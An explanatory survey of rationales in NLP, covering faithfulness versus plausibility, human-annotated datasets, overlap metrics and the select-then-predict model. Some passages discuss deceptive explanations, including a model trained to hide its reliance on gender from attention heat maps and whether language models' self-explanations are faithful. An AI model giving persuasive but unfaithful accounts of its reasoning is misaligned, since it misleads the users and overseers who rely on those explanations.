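# Extractive and free-text rationales in NLP, and their lessons for language models' self-explanations

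## What a rationale is and what it can be asked to show

In natural language processing (NLP), a rationale is a reason offered for a single output of a model. The two main forms are extractive and free-text. An extractive rationale, also known as a highlight, consists of the words, phrases or sentences in the input on which the output is supposedly based. A free-text rationale is written in ordinary prose and may contain words that are not in the input.

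*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, uses the example of a model that classifies the review "This movie is great. I love it." as positive. A highlight for that prediction would pick out "great" and "love". A free-text rationale would be a sentence saying that those two words show the writer liked the film.

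In that case the sentence adds almost nothing to the highlight. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) gives an example where it adds a good deal. The task is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence describes a white race dog running on a track, and the second describes the dog running around his yard. The answer is "contradiction", and the written reason is that people do not usually have a race track in their yard, a fact that no selection of words from the two sentences can state.

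Researchers wanted rationales for practical purposes. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, point to medicine, where a prediction may decide a patient's treatment and someone must be able to check its basis. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, say that people who do not know why a model made a prediction do not know whether to trust it. Developers also hoped to find faults before release, such as a hidden dependence on race or gender, and people affected by a decision needed a specific reason they could contest.

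### The machinery

Most of the models in this literature are classifiers, which assign a text a label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative". A classifier processes the text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It computes a probability for each label, say 0.97 for "positive" and 0.03 for "negative", and outputs the label with the highest probability. Researchers call this predicted probability the model's confidence.

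In the later work, the classifier is usually fine-tuned. Researchers take a network such as BERT, which has learned general patterns of language by filling in blanked-out words, and train it further on labelled examples of the task. The resulting classifier tends to be accurate but hard to interpret, because none of its millions of internal numbers has an obvious meaning.

An extractive rationale can be written as a mask, with a 1 for each selected token and a 0 for each of the others. The film review has nine tokens, counting the two full stops, and the highlight above is the mask 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0. Lei and colleagues also require that the selection be short and that it be sufficient, meaning that a model given only the selected words produces nearly the same output as it would from the full text.

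Highlights can also come from attribution scores, which are numbers that a method assigns to tokens to show how much each one mattered. Attention scores reuse the weights with which a network combines information from different tokens. Gradient scores measure how sharply the output would change if a token's numerical representation changed slightly. A masking method blanks out "great", or replaces it with "OK", and records how far the probability of "positive" falls. LIME, a widely used tool, fits a simple model that imitates the classifier on variations of one input and takes the scores from that simple model. Colouring the text by score produces a heat map, and keeping only the highest-scoring tokens produces a highlight. The scores may not measure what they seem to measure. Lyu and colleagues note that a high attention weight looks like importance, but that the evidence that such tokens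 cause the prediction is doubtful.

### Where the word came from

The word "rationale" at first meant a person's reason. To train classifiers on fewer labelled examples, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) proposed in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* that annotators, who label the training data, should also mark the passages that influenced their choice. They instructed annotators of film reviews to mark the words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film or avoid it.

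The researchers used the marked passages as hints during training. For each passage, they made a copy of the review with that passage deleted, then trained the classifier to be less sure of the copy than of the original. If *w* stands for the classifier's weights, *x* for a positive review and *v* for the copy, the aim was *w·x − w·v ≥ μ*, where *μ* is a chosen margin. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. The classifier was not asked to explain its decisions. The marked passages also did not contain everything it needed, since a classifier trained on them alone did worse than one trained on the reviews without them.

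Lei and colleagues' model selects the passage itself and never sees a human rationale in training, which they present as a difference from the work of Zaidan's group. From then on, "rationale" meant both a person's reason for a label and a machine's supposed reason for an output.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue against the term "rationale" and prefer "highlight", partly because "rationale" already refers to several different things. Their more serious objection is that "rationalization" attributes a human intention to the selection, which may not reflect how the model works. People readily make such attributions. If a translation system always renders "doctor" as a man, users may conclude that it believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit beliefs. Jacovi and Goldberg accept the word for one design, in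 which a model first decides using the full text and a later step selects a passage to support the decision, which is roughly what rationalizing means in ordinary speech. Wiegreffe and Marasović also use "highlights", but "rationale" remains in common use.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The dispute over the word "rationale" reflects a distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, on which the rest of the field depends. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's prediction, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people.

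An explanation can be faithful to the model without convincing readers, and vice versa. Lyu and colleagues give the extreme cases. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but readers would learn nothing from it. For the opposite case, a researcher could ask the intended readers which words they would rely on, then present their answer to them as the explanation of the model. They would find it entirely convincing, even though it had nothing to do with the model.

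Less extreme cases cause the trouble. Suppose a sentiment classifier depends on "the" and "a" because of an accident in its training data. A faithful highlight would mark those words and look like nonsense. The reader couldn't tell from the highlight alone whether the model is strange or the explanation is wrong. Lyu and colleagues also cite an example of the reverse, in which the explanation looks reasonable but is unfaithful. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained a model to put very little attention weight on "he" and "she" while it continued to use gender in its predictions. Anyone who looked at the attention heat map would have thought the model was unbiased.

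Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in legal settings. Their example is a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction.

An explanation can help people in their work without showing how the model made its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the output when the highlight looks sensible, and their decisions improve, even though the highlighted tokens had no part in any prediction. The system is useful because the appearance of the explanation correlates with the model's accuracy, and any such correlation, however weak, will produce some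 benefit.

From this they conclude that a test of faithfulness should use neither human ratings of explanation quality nor the correct labels. People who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The correct labels are unsuitable because a faithful method has to account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. Human ratings and overlap with human-marked passages measure plausibility instead.

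### Disputing, debugging and taking advice

How much an unfaithful highlight matters depends on its intended use. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish three uses. They do not say which property each one requires, but one can infer it from what the user does.

A person who disputes a decision, in a legal setting for example, can object either that the model wrongly ignored some passage or that the highlighted text should have led to a different outcome. Both objections require a strong form of faithfulness, in which the highlight contains everything that influenced the decision. If words outside the highlight also had an influence, the model may not have ignored the passage in question, and an objection based on the highlighted text addresses only part of the basis for the decision.

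Debugging requires rationales to be faithful on the inputs the model gets wrong. A developer wants to know whether the model looked at the wrong part of the input or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part, since the two faults need different fixes. Plausibility doesn't help with this and can mislead the developer. If a method always marks the passage a sensible person would have marked, a model that looked at the wrong passage will seem to have drawn the wrong conclusion from the right one.

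When a model gives advice, the user does not know the right answer. They may trust the model and learn from the passage it highlights, or compare the highlight with their own expectations and adjust their trust. A highlight full of punctuation marks is a good reason to trust the model less, provided the model relied on punctuation. So the user needs an explanation that is both faithful and intelligible, and can then judge for themselves whether it is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg object to making plausibility a goal for the model, because the user wants to understand the decision and a model with that goal aims to persuade them. When the model is wrong, they compare an explanation meant to help the user understand to an innocent mistake, and one meant to persuade to a lie.

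### Three assumptions beneath the tests

All of these uses require faithfulness, which nobody can observe directly, so researchers test for its expected consequences. Jacovi and Goldberg identified, but did not endorse, three assumptions behind the tests in the literature.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. It follows that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models whose predictions always match. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) applied this logic to attention by training models to mimic another model's predictions while producing different attention weights. The assumption also supports testing whether someone who has only the input and the explanation can work out what the model decided. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption, pointing out that different sorting algorithms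 return the same sorted list for every input but use quite different steps.

According to the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. On this assumption, an explanation is unfaithful if it changes greatly after a trivial edit that leaves the output the same. Lyu and colleagues object that a model shown two nearly identical pictures of a cat, one with slightly longer fur, could recognise one cat by the shape of its body and the other by its ears. A faithful explanation would then change, and a test built on the assumption would wrongly judge it unfaithful. Such a test is also harder to apply to text, because every edit replaces, adds or removes something, whereas a change to an image can be too small to see.

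The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Heat maps depend on it because they give each token its own score. So do tests that delete words according to their supposed importance and measure how the prediction changes, including sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The assumption fits language poorly. In a film review, "disappointed" is negative but "not disappointed" is positive, so neither word has a fixed contribution that a single score could represent.

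Tests of this kind can refute faithfulness with a single bad case, but establishing it would require checking an enormous range of inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg expect the refutations to continue indefinitely, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and therefore loses information. The two must diverge on some inputs, and a determined critic will find them. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer a graded notion of faithfulness, under which a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or reliable in some regions of the input space but not in others. In 2020 they left how to measure this as an open problem.

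### When the model writes its own reasons

The distinction has become urgent again because today's language models give a reason for almost any answer on request. These self-explanations are usually fluent free text. Jacovi and Goldberg had already considered a component that learns from human-written explanations to produce a text justifying a model's decision. They observed that plausibility dominates in such a system and nothing guarantees faithfulness. The same concern applies to language models, which learn from vast amounts of human prose.

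In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call self-explanations highly plausible but questionably faithful. They cite studies in which people found the explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. They also argue that none of the three assumptions holds for language models. In their view, a model has no access to the process that generates its outputs, so genuine introspection is unlikely.

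Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report more favourable results. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, self-explanations helped other models predict how the explaining model would answer a slightly different case. They helped more than explanations from an outside model that had given the same answer, even a stronger one, and Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of some self-knowledge. Depending on the explaining model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predicting model to the wrong answer. These measurements are better evidence about whether models have access to their own workings than a general argument that introspection is unlikely, but they cover only two-way choices, most of them built from tabular records of patients, employees and bank customers.

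## Collecting human rationales and scoring models against them

Researchers usually test plausibility by comparing a model's rationale with a person's rationale for the same text. Wiegreffe and Marasović reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations and list two other uses for them: extra guidance in training a classifier, which was Zaidan's purpose, and examples for teaching a model to explain its own predictions. People marked or wrote the explanations in more than 90% of the datasets, and all but one are in English. The annotators' explanations depended heavily on their instructions, so the scores of models judged against those explanations do too.

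### Enough evidence or all of it

Zaidan and colleagues worked with 2,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half positive and half negative. One of the researchers annotated 1,800 of them, marking an average of 8.55 passages per review. Under the guidelines, annotators had to mark enough passages to support the label convincingly, but not every such passage. They could skim a plot summary, and were probably doing too much if they went back to a paragraph to look for more passages.

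Four people, two of the researchers and two paid students, also marked a common set of reviews. The most sparing annotator marked about 5 passages per review and the most thorough about 11. 80% of the sparing annotator's passages overlapped with something the thorough annotator had marked, but only 40% of the thorough annotator's passages overlapped with something the sparing one had marked. Much of that gap comes from how much each person marked rather than from disagreement about what matters. Annotators did sometimes disagree, though. One took the remark that a film "all comes together" despite its numerous flaws as a reason to call the review positive, and another marked part of the same remark as a reason to call it negative.

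Three of the four annotators took roughly twice as long to label a review and mark passages as they did to label it alone, and the fourth took more than four times as long. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such projects, reports that in several later studies marking passages at most doubled the time, and that practice reduced the extra time.

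*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark, a shared collection of datasets and scoring rules. It was meant to check whether a model finds all the evidence for a label, which required fuller annotations than Zaidan's. New annotators were hired to mark everything relevant in some of the movie reviews, and the marked share of the text in the validation reviews rose from 7% to 19%. Medical professionals did the same for articles on clinical trials, taking an average of 31 minutes per article, and the marked share rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. The annotators changed along with the instructions, so the instructions may not account for the whole increase. Even so, a model that marks a fifth of a review will appear to mark far too much when compared with the original annotations, and about the right amount when compared with the new ones.

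Few projects ask annotators for all the evidence. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that most ask them, for example, to select the sentences most useful for the decision, and do not state whether the selection is meant to be complete.

Projects also differ in the unit of text that annotators mark. Annotators marked words and phrases in the movie reviews, but the highlights in FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, are sentences. A highlighted sentence usually includes words irrelevant to the label, while isolated words can be hard to interpret. The 2024 survey cites one study in which people preferred short phrases to single words, and notes that few researchers have studied the question.

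### Written reasons in e-SNLI and CoS-E

Free-text rationales are harder to check, because a worker can type anything. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected them for about 570,000 sentence pairs from an existing natural language inference dataset. The example of the race dog and the yard comes from this collection. Crowd workers saw the first sentence (the premise), the second (the hypothesis) and the correct label. They highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote a reason using those words.

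The highlighting rules depended on the label. If the premise implied the hypothesis, workers had to mark at least one word in the premise. If the two sentences contradicted each other, workers had to mark at least one word in each. For a neutral pair, they could mark words only in the hypothesis, a rule intended to keep them from confusing the two sentences.

Under the neutral rule, a highlight can leave out part of the reason for the label. In one pair, the premise describes a child laughing in a swing with a woman standing behind, and the hypothesis describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The worker explained that a child need not be a daughter and a woman need not be a mother. That reason compares words from both sentences, but the highlight can include words from only one. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that for neutral pairs in e-SNLI, only the written explanations justify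 the label, and the highlights are just a step in writing them.

Camburu and colleagues added automatic checks that required each explanation to have at least three tokens, copy neither sentence, and reuse at least half of the highlighted words. It also had to include words the worker had not highlighted, since a reason should connect the key words to one another. Many workers still wrote formulaic explanations, such as "Just because [whole premise] doesn't mean [whole hypothesis]." The researchers compiled 56 of these templates, searched the dataset for close matches, and had those explanations, 11% of the total, rewritten.

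They also graded 1,000 explanations by hand, with partial credit for giving only some of the necessary points. The error rate was 9.6% overall, but 19.6% for pairs where the premise implied the hypothesis. Workers had an incentive to be brief and often gave one point where several were needed. In many of these pairs, the hypothesis also nearly repeats part of the premise, which leaves little to explain.

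Each training pair has one explanation, while each validation and test pair has three. Camburu and colleagues used the extra explanations to measure how similarly people write, using BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that a text shares with reference texts and is usually given on a scale from 0 to 100. The third explanation scored only 22.5 against the other two. Explanations from a model they had trained scored 22.4, although only about a third of those they checked were correct. They decided that BLEU was unreliable for judging explanations and used human evaluation instead.

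*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) used looser rules for its dataset, CoS-E. The dataset covers multiple-choice questions, such as what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends (the correct answer is "have fun"). For each question, one worker saw the correct answer, highlighted words in the question and wrote an explanation of at least four words. The researchers rejected explanations that merely copied the question or an answer, and replaced stock phrases such as those calling an answer the only obvious option. They acknowledged that many of the remaining explanations were noisy.

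Later researchers showed how noisy the dataset's explanations are. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that the sentence "rivers flow trough valleys", misspelling included, is the explanation for 529 different questions in the second version, probably all written by one person. For *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), one of the researchers sorted that version's development set by hand and found that 88% of the explanations added no background knowledge, which commonsense questions most need. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023) also cites a very low BLEU score between the original explanations and a newly written set. The repeated sentence and the hand sorting are much stronger evidence than this score, which is weak because BLEU was also low between acceptable explanations in e-SNLI.

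These faults affect the score of any model judged by its similarity to CoS-E. *REV* (2022), which proposes a measure of how much new information a rationale adds, compares the crowdsourced explanations with those of a model trained on them. The model's explanations generally supported the right answer but added little information, while many of the human ones were noisy or uninformative. Scoring by similarity to the human text would therefore penalise some of the better explanations. A later dataset, ECQA, has explanations for the same questions that address every answer option, and people preferred these to the ones in CoS-E.

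### The ERASER datasets and their agreement scores

DeYoung and colleagues converted seven datasets to a common format. They kept the highlights from e-SNLI and CoS-E but left out the written explanations. The example counts below are rounded to the nearest hundred, and the share marked refers to the training data.

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Tokens per document | Share marked | Cohen's kappa | Documents compared |
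|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Effect of a treatment, from a trial report | 9,900 | 4,761 | 1.3% | none | none |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages | 10,700 | 3,583 | 6.6% | 0.62 | 199 |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative review | 2,000 | 774 | 9.4% | 0.71 | 96 |
| FEVER | Claims supported or refuted by a text | 110,200 | 327 | 20.0% | 0.85 | 24 |
| MultiRC | Questions that require several sentences | 32,100 | 303 | 17.4% | 0.73 | 99 |
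| CoS-E | Multiple-choice common-sense questions | 10,900 | 28 | 26.6% | 0.62 | 100 |
| e-SNLI | Natural language inference | 568,900 | 16 | 27.3% | 0.74 | 9,807 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce. If *p* is the share of tokens on which they agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). Suppose two people each mark 10 words in a 100-word review, and 6 of the words are the same. They agree on the 6 words both marked and the 86 neither marked, or 92 in all. If each had marked 10 words at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56, well below the raw agreement of 0.92.

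DeYoung and colleagues describe the agreement in their table as substantial or better, but the figures are hard to compare. FEVER's 0.85 comes from only 24 documents. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, the researchers compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own vote, which tends to raise the score. For the other three, they marked a sample themselves and compared it with the existing highlights. Evidence Inference has no score because only one expert read each article. In their 2024 survey, Herrewijnen and colleagues report that studies often find low agreement on rationales, though usually better than chance.

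### Measuring overlap with a human highlight

Exact matching would be too strict, since one extra word rarely changes a highlight's meaning, so ERASER has two measures that credit partial overlap. Suppose a model marks a 6-token passage, a person marks an 8-token passage, and the two passages share 5 tokens.

*Token F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Precision is the share of the tokens the model marked that the person also marked, here 5/6 or 0.83. Recall is the share of the tokens the person marked that the model also marked, here 5/8 or 0.63. F1 is therefore 0.71.

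*Intersection-over-union* (IOU) is the number of tokens that both the model and the person marked, divided by the number that at least one of them marked. In the example, they marked 6 + 8 − 5 = 9 tokens between them, so IOU is 5/9, or 0.56. *IOU F1* compares whole passages instead of tokens, and counts a passage as a match if its IOU with a human passage exceeds 0.5. The example passage is a match, so IOU F1 for this text is 1. With one fewer shared token, IOU would be 4/10 and IOU F1 would drop to 0, while token F1 would only fall to 0.57.

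IOU F1 and token F1 can rank models differently. DeYoung and colleagues trained two versions of Lei's select-then-predict model on the movie reviews. The version that learned from human highlights had an IOU F1 of 0.12 and a token F1 of 0.29, while the version that learned from labels alone had 0.01 and 0.32. A likely reason is that the labels-only version picked scattered words, which count individually toward token F1 but seldom cover half of a phrase.

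Attribution scores rank tokens without selecting any, so they need a third measure, the *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC). To compute it, one calculates precision and recall for the highest-scoring token, then for the top two, and so on, and plots precision against recall. The area under the resulting curve is 1 if every token the person marked ranks above every unmarked token.

An AUPRC means little without a baseline. On CoS-E, attention scores reached 0.61, but random scores reached 0.59. On Evidence Inference, where annotators marked very little of the text, attention scores reached 0.51 and random scores only 0.01. Human agreement provides another comparison. Annotators' highlights in e-SNLI had a token F1 of 0.80 against the majority's, so a model with a token F1 of 0.70 is closer to human performance than that number alone suggests.

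### Whether a model can predict from human highlights

Annotators try to mark the words that support the label, but a classifier may need other parts of the text. Carton, Rathore and Tan tested this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) on six datasets: FEVER, MultiRC, e-SNLI, the movie reviews, a set of short review snippets, and WikiAttack, a set of Wikipedia editors' comments labelled for personal attacks. They trained classifiers on full texts, then gave them only the words people had highlighted and measured the fall in confidence.

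The highlights were often insufficient by this measure. The confidence of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT and the most accurate classifier tested, fell by an average of 0.23 on e-SNLI and 0.15 on MultiRC. On five of the six datasets, it fell more than that of one or both of the simpler, less accurate classifiers. The same human highlight can therefore look better or worse depending on the model.

Two examples show why. For a FEVER claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, the annotator's highlight omitted the album's title, which the reader needs. In an e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" in the premise and is "laying" down in the hypothesis. The annotator marked those two words, which are enough for a person to see the contradiction, so the collapse in the model's confidence reflects a flaw in the model.

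In other cases the measure scores highlights too high. A comment that attacks nobody contains nothing to highlight, and RoBERTa predicts "no attack" even when it receives no text, so an empty highlight appears fully sufficient. Carton and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each highlight with an empty input. If the model's confidence falls by *d* with the highlight alone and by *e* with no text, the corrected score is 1 − *d*/*e*, so a highlight that does no better than an empty input scores 0. After this correction, the highlights for harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty input.

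A fall in confidence does not always mean more wrong answers. When RoBERTa was given only the highlights, its confidence fell by almost the same amount on MultiRC and the review snippets, but its accuracy rose on MultiRC and dropped on the snippets. Carton and colleagues then trained new classifiers on highlights alone to find out whether the earlier ones had lacked information or only lacked training on such fragments. Accuracy improved on four of the six datasets, and on three of those four it exceeded that of a classifier trained and tested on full texts. They judged the human highlights strong on FEVER, MultiRC and the movie reviews, mixed on e-SNLI, and poor on the snippets and WikiAttack.

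Another experiment randomly deleted words from the highlights. The classifier's confidence fell slowly on the movie reviews, the snippets and WikiAttack, because the highlights repeated the same evidence several times. It fell faster on the other three datasets, where words often matter only in combination; for example, "sits" doesn't help predict the label without "laying".

### Advice for new datasets

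Wiegreffe and Marasović draw on these results to advise against using human highlights with low sufficiency to train or evaluate models. They suggest first asking whether a highlight can explain the label at all, which it cannot do for a harmless comment. However, the case of "sits" and "laying" suggests that a person should judge whether the highlighted words are enough, since a classifier may fail even when they are.

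If a review contains the word "great" twice, marking either occurrence is a valid justification, but a highlight is complete only if it marks both. A model that has to mark all the evidence will lose points for marking both if the annotator marked only one. Wiegreffe and Marasović therefore recommend collecting complete highlights wherever the models under test must produce them. They also warn against guessing from a brief description whether existing highlights are complete. DeYoung et al. list FEVER's highlights as complete, while Carton et al. expect them to be incomplete. Both count e-SNLI's as complete, even though its rules prevent workers from marking the premise of a neutral pair. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend publishing the exact instructions and noting which rules are necessary for a valid explanation and which served only to control the workers.

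For written explanations, Wiegreffe and Marasović suggest pilot studies to find out how people naturally explain the task. Even after the rewriting, e-SNLI's explanations largely followed 28 templates, such as "X is another form of Y". They do not consider this a defect, because some tasks call for explanations with a particular structure. Several newer datasets impose a structure from the start, such as a chain of facts leading to the answer to a science question.

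They also propose that one group of workers write explanations and another edit them. In a related project on natural language inference, edited sentences contained fewer accidental patterns that a model could exploit. The unedited explanations remain useful as examples of bad ones. They also recommend training and testing workers on the underlying task, recruiting enough of them that no one person's habits dominate, and collecting several explanations for each example.

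### What agreement with people leaves open

Even a perfect score against excellent annotations would be evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. The two differed in ERASER. Attention scores matched human highlights better than gradient scores did on six of the seven datasets, but on all seven, deleting the tokens ranked highest by attention affected the predictions less than deleting those ranked highest by gradients.

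Human and model rationales can also explain different labels. Zaidan's main annotator and the e-SNLI and CoS-E workers were given the labels they justified, so their highlights support the correct answer. If a model labels a positive review negative, the phrases that recommend the film are a poor standard for judging its explanation. The annotators also may not have reported their own reasons. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that a worker who doubts the given label can offer only a hypothesis or a guess, and they recommend having the same person choose and explain the label, or at least asking whether the worker agrees with it.

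For some tasks, human rationales may not be a good standard for scoring models. Even after intensive training, people struggle to explain how they would detect deception or predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

### Several good reasons for one answer

In their 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues base their view that language models' self-explanations are highly plausible on three studies from 2025 and 2026, all of which used human ratings. They attribute part of this plausibility to training that favours coherent and helpful answers, and part to the models' tendency to agree with users. Other studies compared the models' explanations with human-written ones. A close match with the human highlights in older datasets could partly reflect memorisation, because a recent language model may have seen them in training. DeYoung and colleagues, for example, released ERASER's test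 highlights publicly.

Their main objection to such comparisons is that a single human reference hides legitimate variation. Hate speech annotators with different backgrounds and values may interpret the same post differently and give different labels and reasons. A model whose explanation matches one annotator's can lose points because the dataset contains another's. Wiegreffe and Marasović add that annotators often rate African-American English as more offensive than it is, so a narrow pool of annotators can build its bias into the standard.

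Annotators who agree on an answer can still differ in how they choose their rationales. The 2024 survey describes a legal dataset in which some annotators reasoned from the document as a whole and others marked only the minimum. A majority vote over their highlights could produce a selection that none of them would have made.

Judgments of an explanation also depend on the judge's expertise. In medical diagnosis, technical vocabulary may impress a layperson even when a doctor would recognise the explanation as wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore want researchers to record who is judging. They also want researchers to accept several valid explanations where a task is ambiguous or subjective.

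Researchers can preserve the variation between annotators by storing each person's highlights separately. HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts, has three sets of highlights per post, so researchers can weight each word by how many people marked it. They can also compare a model with each annotator and keep the best score. This is fairer to a model that gives an unusual but valid reason, but it also makes the test easier to pass, since a model could score well by matching the most careless annotator. That would be a serious problem with data like CoS-E's, so researchers need to check the extra references before counting them as valid alternatives.

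## Building a model that predicts only from the text it selects

Even a close match between a model's highlight and a person's does not show that the model used those words, so some researchers changed the model itself. In a select-then-predict model, a selector network picks words from the input, and a predictor network produces the output from those words alone. Lei and colleagues pioneered this design for neural networks in 2016, and most later versions keep both networks but train them differently.

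### How the selector and predictor learn

Lei and colleagues' main example is a beer review, from which the model predicts the reviewer's rating for an aspect such as appearance or smell. The selector reads the whole review, *x₁, …, xₙ*, and computes a probability of selection for each word. It then draws a mask *z* at random from those probabilities. If the choices are independent, the probability of a particular mask is the product

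*p(z|x) = p(z₁|x) · p(z₂|x) · … · p(zₙ|x)*

For example, if three words have selection probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the mask 1 1 0 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65. In a second, recurrent version, each word's probability also depends on the choices made for earlier words, so the selector can learn to continue a phrase or avoid picking the same word twice.

The predictor receives the selected words and outputs a rating between 0 and 1. Its error is the squared difference from the reviewer's rating *y*, rescaled to the same range:

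*L(z, x, y) = (predictor(z, x) − y)²*

If the reviewer gave four stars out of five (0.8) and the predictor outputs 0.7, the error is 0.01.

So far, nothing prevents the selector from picking the entire review. Lei and colleagues therefore add two penalties:

*Ω(z) = λ₁ · (number of selected words) + λ₂ · (number of breaks)*

A break is a place where a selected word stands next to an unselected one, or |*zₜ − zₜ₋₁*| = 1 in symbols. The first penalty favours short selections and the second favours phrases over scattered words. Here are two masks for an eight-word sentence, each of which selects four words:

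| | It | has | a | lovely | ruby | red | colour | overall | Selected | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contiguous | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Broken | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

In the beer experiments, λ₁ was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and λ₂ was twice λ₁. With λ₁ = 0.0003, the penalty is 4 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0024 for the contiguous mask and 4 × 0.0003 + 7 × 0.0006 = 0.0054 for the broken one. The difference of 0.003 is about a third of the average squared error of the researchers' best full-text model, 0.0087. To be selected over the contiguous words, the scattered words would have to lower the squared error by more than this difference.

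The total cost of a mask is *L + Ω*. Since the mask is random, training minimises the expected cost, which is the average over all possible masks, weighted by their probabilities:

*E[cost] = Σ p(z|x) · cost(z, x, y)*, summed over every mask *z*

An eight-word sentence has 256 masks. The average review in the collection has 145 words, so it has about 4 × 10⁴³ masks, far too many to sum over.

Training doesn't need the sum itself, only its gradient, which shows how the expected cost would change with each of the selector's weights. Only *p(z|x)* depends on those weights, so the gradient is

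*∇E[cost] = Σ cost(z, x, y) · ∇p(z|x)*

The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log *p* = ∇*p* / *p*, so one can replace ∇*p* with *p* · ∇log *p*:

*∇E[cost] = Σ p(z|x) · cost(z, x, y) · ∇log p(z|x)*

Every term now contains the probability of its mask, which makes the sum an average over masks drawn from the selector. A few random draws are enough to estimate it. The computer multiplies each draw's loss by ∇log *p* and averages the results over the draws. Moving the selector's weights against this gradient makes high-loss masks less likely. The predictor's gradient is simpler, because once a mask is drawn, the predictor's error is a differentiable function of its weights. The two networks learn together from the ratings alone. The selector's sampling method, called REINFORCE, comes from reinforcement learning.

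### The beer-review experiment

Lei and colleagues used about 1.5 million reviews from the website BeerAdvocate. A beer rated highly for one aspect tends to be rated highly for the others (the average correlation is 63.5%), so a model could predict the appearance rating from remarks about smell. To reduce this problem, the researchers chose 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each aspect in which that aspect's rating was hard to predict from the other ratings. They left out taste because its rating was still too strongly correlated with the overall rating.

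The test used 994 reviews in which people had labelled each sentence with the aspect or aspects it discussed. Precision was the share of selected words that lay in sentences about the right aspect. For appearance, the recurrent version of the select-then-predict model reached 96.3% precision while selecting 14% of the words. An attention model, limited to its highest-scoring 13% of words, reached 80.6%. The select-then-predict model also did better on smell (95.1% against 88.4%) and palate (80.2% against 65.3%), with both models selecting 7% of the words for each aspect.

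This test only checks whether the selected words are in the right sentences. In a sentence about appearance, "has a" would score as well as "ruby red". The test does not check whether the selector missed important words or whether the selected words express the reviewer's opinion, and it does not measure faithfulness.

In a second experiment, the model had to find similar questions on a technical help forum, using only part of each question. The score was mean average precision, which is higher when the similar questions appear nearer the top of a ranked list. The model scored 53.0 with full question bodies and 54.6 with the roughly 12% of the text that the recurrent selector chose. The selections often included error messages, which are useful for matching questions. The discarded text was mostly noise in this case, so leaving it out did not lower the score.

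### Why sampling makes training unstable

Suppose a text consists of one word, which the selector selects with probability 0.5. The loss is 0.02 if the word is selected and 0.05 if it is not, so selecting it is better. The selector computes the probability from an internal score, and with respect to that score ∇log *p* is 0.5 for a draw that selects the word and −0.5 for a draw that omits it. The gradient estimate is therefore 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010 for the first kind of draw and 0.05 × −0.5 = −0.025 for the second. Their average, −0.0075, is the correct gradient, and a gradient descent step using it would raise the probability of selecting the word. But half of all draws give 0.010, which has the wrong sign, so a step using that estimate lowers the probability.

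Averaging over many draws removes the error, but training uses only a few at a time. In a real review, the problem is worse because a single loss applies to the whole mask. A useful word drawn with many useless ones becomes less likely along with them. The predictor also changes during training, so the same mask can have a different loss later.

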